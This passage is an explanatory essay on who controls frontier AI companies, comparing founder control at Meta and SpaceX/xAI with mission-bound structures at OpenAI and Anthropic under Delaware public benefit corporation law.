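# Founder control and mission-bound control of frontier AI companies

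## Who decides at a company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models of their day. Four of the best known, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, differ in who controls them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds most of its shareholder votes. Elon Musk holds most of the shareholder votes at SpaceX, the rocket company he combined with xAI in 2026. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect most of the board. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders have also held a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters.

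People disagree about which of these arrangements is safest when the product may be dangerous. Defenders of founder control argue that a founder with a secure position is free to wait when a model looks risky. Critics answer that nobody can overrule a secure founder who misjudges the risk, and some would give the power to a body with no money at stake. Both sides assume some knowledge of company law.

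### Shareholders, directors and executives

A corporation separates owning from managing. Shareholders invest money in exchange for shares, which carry a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote. They mainly use their votes to elect a board of directors, a small group (seven people at Anthropic, nine at SpaceX) that oversees the company. The board hires the chief executive and other senior officers, who run the company day to day.

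Most of the rules come from the law of the state where a company incorporates. Large American companies usually choose Delaware, as Anthropic did, according to the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Delaware's judges have treated this as a basic principle since at least *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), which the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) cites for the point that directors, not stockholders, manage the company. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but the difference is small here because every state has its own equivalent of section 141, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts.

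Shareholders therefore have less say than the word "owner" suggests. They elect directors, and under section 141(k) holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director, with or without cause. Some large transactions, such as mergers, also need their consent. They have no right to order the company to sell or withdraw a product.

Under Section 141(a), the board manages the company unless the certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state and usually called the charter, provides otherwise. Unusual structures depend on that kind of flexibility. A charter may also let one class of shares elect some of the directors by itself. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause, however many votes everyone else has. Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special class of stock.

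Directors are fiduciaries, which the course-text publisher Lumen Learning defines as people who hold power for another's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, sets out two duties that directors owe the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's or to break the law for profit. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the regulations that apply to it. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what managers give them.

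Judges enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. A director breaches the duty of care only through gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then, a company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages, though never for disloyalty.

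Courts defer to directors who release a risky but lawful model after studying the evidence, and also to directors who hold it back and give up the revenue. In an ordinary corporation, directors consider which legal and ethical course is best for stockholders, so they can justify a delay by pointing to the lawsuits, lost customers or ruined reputation that a release might cause. A board would have a weaker defense if it announced that a delay would permanently hurt stockholders and that it was choosing the delay for the sake of humanity.

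Courts look more closely at a deal when a director or a dominant shareholder is on both sides of it. Even then, section 144 of the Delaware statute now shields most transactions with a controlling stockholder if disinterested directors or disinterested stockholders approve them properly, or if the terms are fair. Releasing a model is not usually such a deal, so a founder who releases one will face no closer scrutiny in court than a hired manager would.

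### One release, followed through

Suppose a company has one vote per share and no dominant owner. Microsoft and Apple were like this in 2023, when the fund manager Vanguard had the largest stake in each at about 8%, according to Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023). The company has trained a model that can find and exploit unknown security holes in widely used software, and its managers want to sell access. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had this ability and restricted access to the model.

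The staff who test the model have the first chance to object. They can write an alarming report, refuse to sign off, or resign, but the company's own rules determine whether anyone must listen. Many developers publish a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a stop, but the framework can still leave the final decision to management. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

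At the imaginary company, too, the decision now reaches the chief executive, who can block the release more simply than anyone else, without a vote or a lawyer. If the chief executive agrees to the release, the model will normally be released unless someone intervenes.

The board can order a delay, ask for more tests, or dismiss the chief executive. But no general rule of Delaware law requires a company to put a product release to its board. Directors get most of their information from the managers they oversee, and they cannot act on the security finding if nobody tells them about it.

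A board that does act can still fail. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. This is good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board that has legal authority. But an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode is a poor guide to how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model.

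Shareholders are further from the decision. They cannot instruct the chief executive, and they would probably learn of the problem only after the release. They could vote against the directors at the annual meeting, but the sitting board usually proposes the only candidates. Removing directors early takes a majority of the votes, so if the largest holder has 8%, many institutions would have to vote together. If the board is staggered, so that only a third of the seats come up each year, the law lets shareholders remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise.

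Investors can sell their shares at any moment, however, and that pressure may well favour the release. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said of Anthropic in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if a company makes safety decisions that hurt its earnings, the stock price will react and investors will have reason to push back. Investors could instead fear the liability from a reckless launch more than the lost sales, but only if they know about the danger and expect the company to pay for it.

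A judge would normally review a decision to release a model only after the release, and would ask how the directors reached their decision, not whether it was wise. This limit on review would not protect directors who knew the release was illegal. A regulator with the statutory power to block a release could act sooner.

Inside this company, only the chief executive and the board have the authority to stop the launch before it happens. Neither needs anyone else's agreement, and neither has a legal duty to put the public's safety above the stockholders' return.

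### Votes, seats and command

News reports often say that someone "controls" a company, and the word can refer to at least three different powers. One is a majority of votes at shareholder meetings. Another is the power to choose the board's directors. A third is the authority to direct employees day to day, which belongs to the chief executive.

In a simple company, whoever has most of the votes can choose the board, and the board chooses the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and also has enough votes to choose its board. On 1 October 2026 he held about 60.6% of the votes with 13.4% of the shares, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). When Meta announced a new class of non-voting stock that month, holders of its ordinary public shares had no vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News'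 *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the directors, and Musk's shares let him decide matters that need shareholder approval. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Lucian Bebchuk, who teaches corporate governance at Harvard Law School, described this as uncommon in Wang and Binnie's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026). Usually the board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who objects has to replace the board. If SpaceX's board wanted to stop Musk from releasing an xAI model, it could not threaten to dismiss him, which is the strongest threat an ordinary board has.

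Anthropic's co-founders act through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. At an ordinary company that would be enough to fill every board seat. At Anthropic, as Stokel-Walker explains, the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, which leaves the founders' votes to settle the other three. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust does not manage operations. Dario Amodei, one of the seven founders, is the chief executive. It is less clear who would have the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question.

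The stock exchange label "controlled company" can mislead because it covers different kinds of control. It applies to a listed company in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, and such a company may skip some requirements on board independence. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes. Anthropic also qualifies, but Reuters (2026) traced its status to the trust's power over the board, which is separate from the founders' 50.1%.

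### Where the four companies stand

Founder control exists where one founder, or a small group of founders, holds enough votes to decide shareholder matters whatever the other shareholders want. Founders usually gain this control through dual-class stock, meaning two or more kinds of share with unequal votes, typically ten for each insider's share and one for each share the public buys. Dual-class stock is also common outside AI laboratories. It gave Larry Page and Sergey Brin 51.3% of the votes at Google in 2023, according to Observer.

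In a mission-bound structure, a body without a profit stake has legal power over a company and must use that power for a stated purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine such a body with a public benefit corporation, a corporate form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its charter. This form alone would not make a company mission-bound, because it changes what directors must consider but may leave the power to choose them with people who want a return.

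| Company | Who holds most shareholder votes | Who elects most directors | Do directors have a mission duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60.6% | Zuckerberg | No |
| xAI (inside SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Musk, through Class B shares | No |
| OpenAI | The Foundation has 26% of the equity, which is not a measure of votes | OpenAI Foundation (all directors) | Yes |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders through Founder LLC, 50.1% on general matters | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) | Yes |

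OpenAI has not listed its shares, and its row has an equity figure where the others have votes. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director regardless of the size of its stake. Its Safety and Security Committee may also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds, whereas the imaginary company above had nobody in that position.

Anthropic meets both definitions. Its founders can win a general shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposes them, and its trust can choose most of the board. The founders' power differs from Zuckerberg's because a majority of the seven directs how Founder LLC votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so Amodei would need three colleagues to agree with him. Anthropic told investors that the founders are well suited to steward its mission. Outside readers have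 been more wary. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and Tallarita told NPR that a fight over whether to hold back a model could lead to the same alliance.

The two kinds of company therefore differ in degree. SpaceX is at one end, because Musk controls the votes, the board seats and the management, and he cannot be removed without his own consent. Meta is close to it. Anthropic is somewhere in the middle, and how close it is to Meta depends on whether its founders and trustees ever seriously disagree. OpenAI is on paper the furthest from founder control, but many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

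## Founder control at Meta and xAI

Dual-class stock gives Mark Zuckerberg about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, though he holds less than a seventh of its shares. It also gives Elon Musk more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, though he holds less than half of its shares.

### How a minority of shares becomes a majority of votes

Take a company with 100 shares. The founder keeps 13, each with ten votes, and the public holds the other 87, each with one. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. In general, if a founder holds a fraction e of all the shares, entirely in ten-vote stock, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's fraction v of the votes is:

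v = 10e / (10e + 1 − e)

The numerator is the founder's votes and the denominator is all votes. The founder has exactly half when 10e equals 1 − e, so e is one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder with slightly more than that wins every ordinary shareholder vote, even if all the other holders vote the other way.

| Founder's fraction of the shares (e) | Founder's fraction of the votes (v) |
|---|---|
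| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13% | 59.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% |
| 30% | 81.1% |

Ten-vote stock also protects a founder's control when the company issues new shares. A founder with one-vote shares whose stake fell from 30% to 15% would lose half of his voting power. With ten-vote shares, the same fall cuts his share of the votes from 81% to 64%, still enough to win any vote that needs a simple majority. This protection is valuable at companies that keep issuing stock to pay staff, buy other firms and build data centers.

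When a founder sells a ten-vote share, it typically becomes a one-vote share, so the founder loses ten votes and the buyer gains one.

### Zuckerberg and Meta's board

Meta comes very close to the textbook case. On 1 April 2026 it had 2.2 billion one-vote Class A shares and 342 million ten-vote Class B shares, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2026) it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting. Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares and a small number of Class A shares, which together gave him about 13.5% of the equity and 60.8% of the votes. The formula gives 60.9% for the same stake, which is close because hardly anyone else owns ten-vote stock. His share of the votes had fallen to 60.6% by October. The fund manager BlackRock held about 6% of Meta's equity and 2.8% of the votes, according to the latest figures it had reported.

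If the shares he sold fell to one vote each, Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his holding before losing his voting majority. The non-voting stock that Meta announced in October 2026 could let him keep that majority with less than 9.1% of the equity, because shares without votes add to the company's equity but not to the denominator of the formula.

Zuckerberg also chairs the board. As a counterweight, the independent directors appoint a lead independent director, currently Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy secretary of the US Treasury. Kimmitt can put items on the board's agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement, call special meetings, and convene the independent directors without management present. He also leads the annual evaluation of Zuckerberg's performance.

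Eleven of the twelve directors Meta's board nominated in 2026 are independent under Nasdaq rules. A committee of independent directors has sole authority to recommend candidates to the board, so Zuckerberg cannot add someone to the company's list of nominees on his own. The committee also approves his pay, but this gives it little leverage because he takes a salary of $1 a year and receives no bonus or new stock.

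Meta's independent directors have closer ties to the company and to Zuckerberg than the label "independent" may suggest. Several of them run companies that buy advertising from Meta or sell services to it. Peggy Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019. Meta's board may be right in its conclusion that none of its outside directors has a relationship that would interfere with independent judgment, but it was assessing its own members.

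Meta's board has the formal power to order Zuckerberg to hold back a model or to dismiss him as chief executive, because the company's executives serve at its discretion. But all the directors stand for election every year, so he could vote out the whole board at the next annual meeting, if not sooner. A board that defied him would depend on his reluctance to replace it.

Meta's board committees have no veto either. The audit and privacy committee, among many other duties, oversees the legal compliance of Meta's generative AI products. The risk and strategy committee reviews the company's strategic priorities and makes recommendations. Neither committee's published responsibilities include the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

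Meta's board is under one restraint that Zuckerberg's votes cannot remove. A consent order with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, requires members of the audit and privacy committee to meet independence standards. But the order is about privacy and does not give the committee authority over whether Meta releases a dangerous model.

In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed that Meta move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. NorthStar claimed that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. Meta's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the current share structure lets the board and management focus on the long term. The proposal could not pass without Zuckerberg's support, since all other shareholders together hold 39.2% of the votes.

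In practice, Class A shareholders' position is even weaker because many do not vote. Judging by the attendance Meta (2026) reported, about a fifth of Class A shares were not represented at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, while nearly all Class B shares were. Class B shares therefore carried about 66% of the votes present.

PRI, a network of institutional investors, notes in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* that Meta's published vote totals do not separate the two share classes, and it supports a proposal to publish the split. Without the split, nobody outside the company can see exactly how ordinary shareholders voted, so a figure like NorthStar's 88% must rest on an assumption about how Zuckerberg voted. The assumption is reasonable, but Meta could settle the matter by publishing the numbers, which its board has called unnecessary.

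### How xAI came to be part of SpaceX

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, became part of SpaceX through two mergers. It bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX then acquired xAI, which had by then dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, on 2 February 2026. In its accounts, SpaceX treated both mergers as transactions between companies under common control, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In plain terms, Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

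SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. It offered about 556 million shares at $135 each, for $75 billion. The buyers received about 4% of the company's equity and less than 1% of its votes.

The merger with SpaceX made xAI's funding more secure. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on capital projects, more than the rocket and satellite businesses combined. The segment that consists mostly of Starlink, the satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion that year.

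A separate xAI with losses like these would have had to keep raising money from outside investors, who could have refused or set conditions. Inside SpaceX, Musk can use the satellite profits and the proceeds of the listing. I think the investors were a weak check anyway, because they had funded xAI willingly. Some of them also benefited from the listing. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the proceeds, partly to repay debt held by xAI's investors.

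### Counting Musk's votes

SpaceX's Class A and Class B shares carry the same number of votes per share as Meta's. In the amended prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX put Musk's voting power after the listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks managing the sale used their option to buy extra shares. The final prospectus kept the same price and number of shares, according to orthogonal.info's blog post *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*. SpaceX (2026) then announced that the banks had used their option in full, so 82.3% is the best figure for the day the sale closed.

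News reports gave different numbers. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk at about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. The difference is probably due to an unusual block of 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned the right to keep.

Musk earns one billion of these shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market values and on data centers off the Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. He can vote the shares before he earns them, and they carry about a fifth of all SpaceX's votes. They add to his margin of control, though he would control the company without them. Without these shares and those SpaceX sold in the listing, the June share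 counts give almost exactly the 79% and 42% in the April report.

Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's voting power at 85.1% in May, based on the first public version of the prospectus. That was before the sale of new shares, which alone would have lowered the figure only to about 84.4%, so either the holdings or the method of counting them must also have changed between May and June. A figure of 83.8% also circulated, but none of these differences affects who controls the company.

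Musk owns roughly 46% of SpaceX, counting his unearned shares, and the formula would predict that he has nearly 90% of the votes. His actual voting power is lower because other people hold about 8% of the Class B stock and some of his own shares are Class A.

Even large purchases barely dilute Musk's control. SpaceX estimated in June that using its option to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, would take about 444 million new Class A shares, worth $60 billion at the listing price. Issuing them would lower his voting power by about 0.6 percentage points.

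### Who can remove Musk

According to the June figures, Musk has about 92% of the Class B votes. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he can keep both jobs while he holds those shares. Class B holders also elect most of the board, and Musk currently controls the election of the remaining directors, in which all shares vote together.

This class vote makes Musk's position more durable than Zuckerberg's. When Musk sells a Class B share, it generally becomes a Class A share, so the class shrinks. The other Class B holders have about 480 million shares between them, so Musk could sell nine-tenths of his Class B stock and still hold more than half of the class. He could then choose most of the board, unless some other term of the charter ended that right first. He would need Class B shares amounting to less than 4% of the company to do this. Zuckerberg has no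 such class vote, and under the present structure he needs about 9.1% of Meta to keep control.

### Limits on suing

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually claiming that directors or executives harmed it. Any damages go to the company. NorthStar's statement in support of its proposal cites a $190 million settlement of Meta shareholders' claims that the company's directors failed to oversee Zuckerberg and former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg in the illegal harvesting of users' data. NorthStar describes it as the second-largest settlement on record in a failed-oversight case.

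Such a suit would be harder to bring against SpaceX's directors. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require anyone bringing a derivative suit to own a minimum stake of up to 3% of the shares. At the listing price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. If SpaceX applied the full 3%, very few investors other than Musk could sue alone, however strong their case.

SpaceX's bylaws also restrict where and how shareholders may sue and require arbitration in some cases. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, hearings are usually closed to the public, and the losing side has little chance of appeal. SpaceX warned investors that these provisions could limit the claims they can pursue, raise the cost of pursuing them and affect the remedies they can obtain.

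This probably matters less for safety than for deals in which Musk is on both sides, such as the purchase of xAI, because courts rarely second-guess a lawful release. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which might show that executives knew about a danger and hid it from the board. Confidential arbitration makes the public less likely to see such documents.

### A disputed release at each company

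As controlled companies, Meta and SpaceX need not have a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee or an independent process for nominating directors. Meta has chosen to keep all three, though it could reverse that choice. SpaceX told investors that it intends to rely on some of the exemptions. This difference affects who would take part in an argument about safety.

Suppose that testers at Meta found that a new model could break into widely used software, and Zuckerberg wanted to release it anyway. Kimmitt could put the release on the agenda, the independent directors could meet without Zuckerberg, and a majority could vote to hold the model back. Zuckerberg would then have to give way or publicly remove directors, which would probably lead to resignations and a fall in the share price. He might well give way, and he might also have been right about the model. But if he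 insisted, his own view of the risk would decide whether Meta released it.

SpaceX's directors could also vote against a release, but they could not back the vote with a threat to dismiss Musk. Resigning would draw attention to the danger, but Musk's votes would decide who filled their seats at the next election.

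## What a public benefit duty asks of directors

Even a founder who judges the risk of a release correctly can have a financial reason to go ahead, because a company can do far more damage than it can pay for. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1.5 trillion might have a model whose release has a 99% chance of earning $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) gave $1.5 trillion as the expected valuation for Anthropic before its listing.

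The harm would wipe the company out, but its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only the value of their shares. In billions of dollars, their expected gain is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,500 = 4.8. Even if the victims received the company's whole value, they would still be $3.5 trillion short.

| | Release goes well (99%) | Release causes harm (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
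| Shareholders | +$20 billion | −$1.5 trillion | +$4.8 billion |
| Everyone else | 0 | −$3.5 trillion | −$35 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$20 billion | −$5 trillion | −$30.2 billion |

A company run for its owners would release the model. It makes little difference whether the owner is one founder or a thousand pension funds, since every share has the same chances of gain and loss. A founder with his whole fortune in the company might refuse in order to avoid a 1% chance of losing it, but he would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was $2 trillion or $5 trillion.

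With these payoffs, shareholders gain on average if the chance of harm is below about 1.3%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below about 0.4%. Between those two figures, a release benefits shareholders but imposes losses on other people that are larger than the shareholders' gains. The range would be wider if victims could not prove that the model caused their losses, because the company would then pay less.

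Many shareholders also own pieces of other companies, which would suffer in a $5 trillion disaster, so they might prefer caution. An ordinary board has no duty to them as owners of those other companies. A Meta shareholder argued roughly that it should in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), but Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors serve stockholders as claimants on the value of the specific company they direct. Nathan Cook, a vice chancellor (judge) of the same court, quoted that passage in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) and added that an ordinary board may consider other people only as a means to stockholders' benefit.

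An ordinary board could still cite the risk of lawsuits as a reason to delay the model, but if it believed the figures in the table, it would know that the delay cost its stockholders money.

### The Delaware statute

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which may be the reduction of a harm. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

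Each company writes its own statement of public benefit. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). OpenAI Group's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

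Section 365(b) gives directors who do the balancing a legal safe harbor. They satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with a fortune in Anthropic shares could therefore probably vote for a lucrative release and still count as disinterested.

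The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses the results itself. No law requires an independent audit, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Some PBCs voluntarily seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices.

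### Must directors weigh the public?

A public benefit duty can be relied on to restrain an AI company only if directors must weigh the public's interests, somebody can sue if they do not, and a court would then find a breach.

The word "shall" in section 365(a) supports the claim that directors must weigh the public's interests, but the section does not set how much weight anyone's interests get. In the example, a board that valued a dollar lost by outsiders as highly as a dollar gained by stockholders would refuse the release. A board that valued the outsiders' dollar at less than about 14 cents (4.8 divided by 35) would go ahead, and could truthfully say that it had balanced the interests.

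In practice directors would be more likely to argue about the probability of harm. If the managers put it at 0.3%, the release looks good for society as well as for stockholders, and the duty to balance does not settle whose estimate to believe. A board that asked only its own managers could get an estimate that favors release without deciding to neglect the public.

The named benefit can also favor releasing a model. Anthropic's purpose is both to develop advanced AI and to do so responsibly, so its directors could argue that revenue from a model keeps a careful developer at the frontier. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Directors who believed this could sincerely defend many risky releases as serving the mission.

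### Who can sue

Members of the public cannot enforce the duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they would gain from the public benefit. Someone injured by a model could still sue the company, and Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But such a suit comes after the harm and cannot recover more than the company has.

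Stockholders can sue to enforce the balance if they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and investors can pool their shares to reach it. This is much lower than the threshold Texas law would let SpaceX set. OpenAI is unlisted, so a plaintiff there needs the full 2%.

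In the example, a stockholder who sued would be paying lawyers to stop a release that raises the expected value of his own shares. Some might sue anyway, such as a charitable foundation, an employee who joined for the mission, or an activist who bought $2 million of stock in order to sue. But a stockholder who thought the board too cautious would have a financial reason to sue, and could do so under the same section by claiming that the directors had given too little weight to investors' money.

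### Would a court find a breach?

Until July 2026 no Delaware court had ruled directly on PBC directors' duties, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The uncertainty had discouraged companies from becoming PBCs, including the online marketplace Etsy, which cited it in 2017 as one of its reasons.

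The case Cook decided concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower was about to fall below the minimum cash balance its loan agreements required. Two funds that had lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock offered emergency money on condition that they could convert their debt into shares at a low price. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. The funds would own about 85% of the company, and everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74.5% to 15%.

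Holders of more than half of MPower's stock wrote to the board to object and to ask for a vote, but the board did not hold one. A committee of three independent directors, with its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and then approved the deal. Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

Cook dismissed the case without a trial. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. Cook left open whether a stricter test of reasonableness might apply when control of a PBC changes hands, but found that the plaintiffs would have failed it too. He reasoned that because PBC directors must weigh three interests, a plaintiff who claims they were uninformed must allege facts about all three. This complaint dealt only with the price.

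The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing, because they knew of no record of it. Cook rejected this as an attempt to make the directors prove their innocence. He pointed out that the plaintiffs could have used their statutory right to inspect the company's books but chose not to.

This part of the ruling gives a stockholder suing over safety some hope. A stockholder who obtained the reports of an AI company's testers might be able to show that the directors never saw a warning, or saw it and asked no questions about it, and so argue that the board was uninformed about the people the release affected. That argument would be much harder to make if the directors had read the report, discussed it for an afternoon and approved the release.

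The directors' judgment itself would be almost immune from challenge. Cook treated the words about "ordinary, sound judgment" as the old test for corporate waste, which is met only if a company received essentially nothing for what it gave. A company that releases a model with a 99% chance of earning $20 billion has received something, so on Cook's reading a court would never consider the $5 trillion. A plaintiff would be asking for new law. A later judge might decline to apply a test from a financing dispute to a decision that endangered the public, since the statute does not mention what the company received, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with Cook.

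Directors who fail to meet the balancing requirement face little financial risk. Under section 365(c), such a failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when there is no conflict of interest, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness would therefore normally also excuse this failure.

The safe harbor may also protect people other than directors. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out that the statute deems protected directors to have met their duties, so no one else can have aided a breach. The claim against the two funds at MPower failed for this reason. An investor who pressed an AI company's board to approve a release could rely on the same defense.

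Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, concluded that an informed and disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. This benefits directors who don't want to be careful as much as those who do.

### The sale of Twitter

The duty is more useful to a board that wants to turn money down. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a reprint of an Associated Press report, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

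This probably goes a little too far. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook cites, says the duty to take the highest price falls on a board that has decided to sell. A board that has not decided to sell can refuse more freely, provided it can argue that stockholders will do better by waiting. Gadinis is right, though, that an ordinary board could not have refused just because it distrusted the buyer. According to Strine, once the duty applies, a board cannot consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward.

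Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no duty to get the best price in a sale of the company, because such a duty would contradict their statutory duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. If Twitter had been a PBC whose charter named healthy public conversation as its benefit, its directors could have rejected Musk's offer as harmful to that purpose and would have had a good defense in court.

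The directors could also have accepted Musk's bid. He presented it as a defense of free speech, and directors who agreed with him could have said that the sale served both the public and the stockholders. The safe harbor would probably have covered either decision. The duty also wouldn't have protected the directors' jobs. Stockholders who wanted Musk's money could have voted for new directors, who would have been free to balance those interests differently. A company can even drop its PBC status, as xAI did.

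### Balancing and mission-only duties

OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for safety and security issues. CNA reported that the charter of OpenAI Group requires directors to consider only the mission on these issues, not stockholders' interests. OpenAI filed the charter in October 2025 as part of its restructuring agreements with two state attorneys general.

In the example, an Anthropic director may consider the stockholders' $4.8 billion and decide how much weight to give it, but an OpenAI director must disregard it. For the OpenAI director, if profit were the release's only benefit, no level of earnings could justify even a small chance of serious harm.

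The stricter rule is looser than it sounds, because real releases bring other benefits that directors may count toward the mission. A model might speed up medical research or help defenders find security holes before attackers do. Directors might count revenue too, since OpenAI's stated mission includes conducting and funding AI research. A director could argue that profits from this model would pay for safety work on the next one, and that would be an argument about the mission, at least in form.

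The rule also applies only to safety and security issues, so somebody has to decide which questions qualify. A proposal to shorten testing by two weeks to beat a competitor could come to the board as a safety decision or a scheduling decision.

Still, a rule that excludes stockholders' interests lets a dissenting director object that a colleague's argument about revenue should not be considered at all. Under Anthropic's balancing duty, the same argument is legitimate, and the dissenter can only say that it deserves less weight. It is unclear how a court would treat OpenAI's rule, because the statute requires every PBC board to balance all three interests, and the MPower case did not involve a charter that required directors to ignore one of them.

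### What Anthropic told investors

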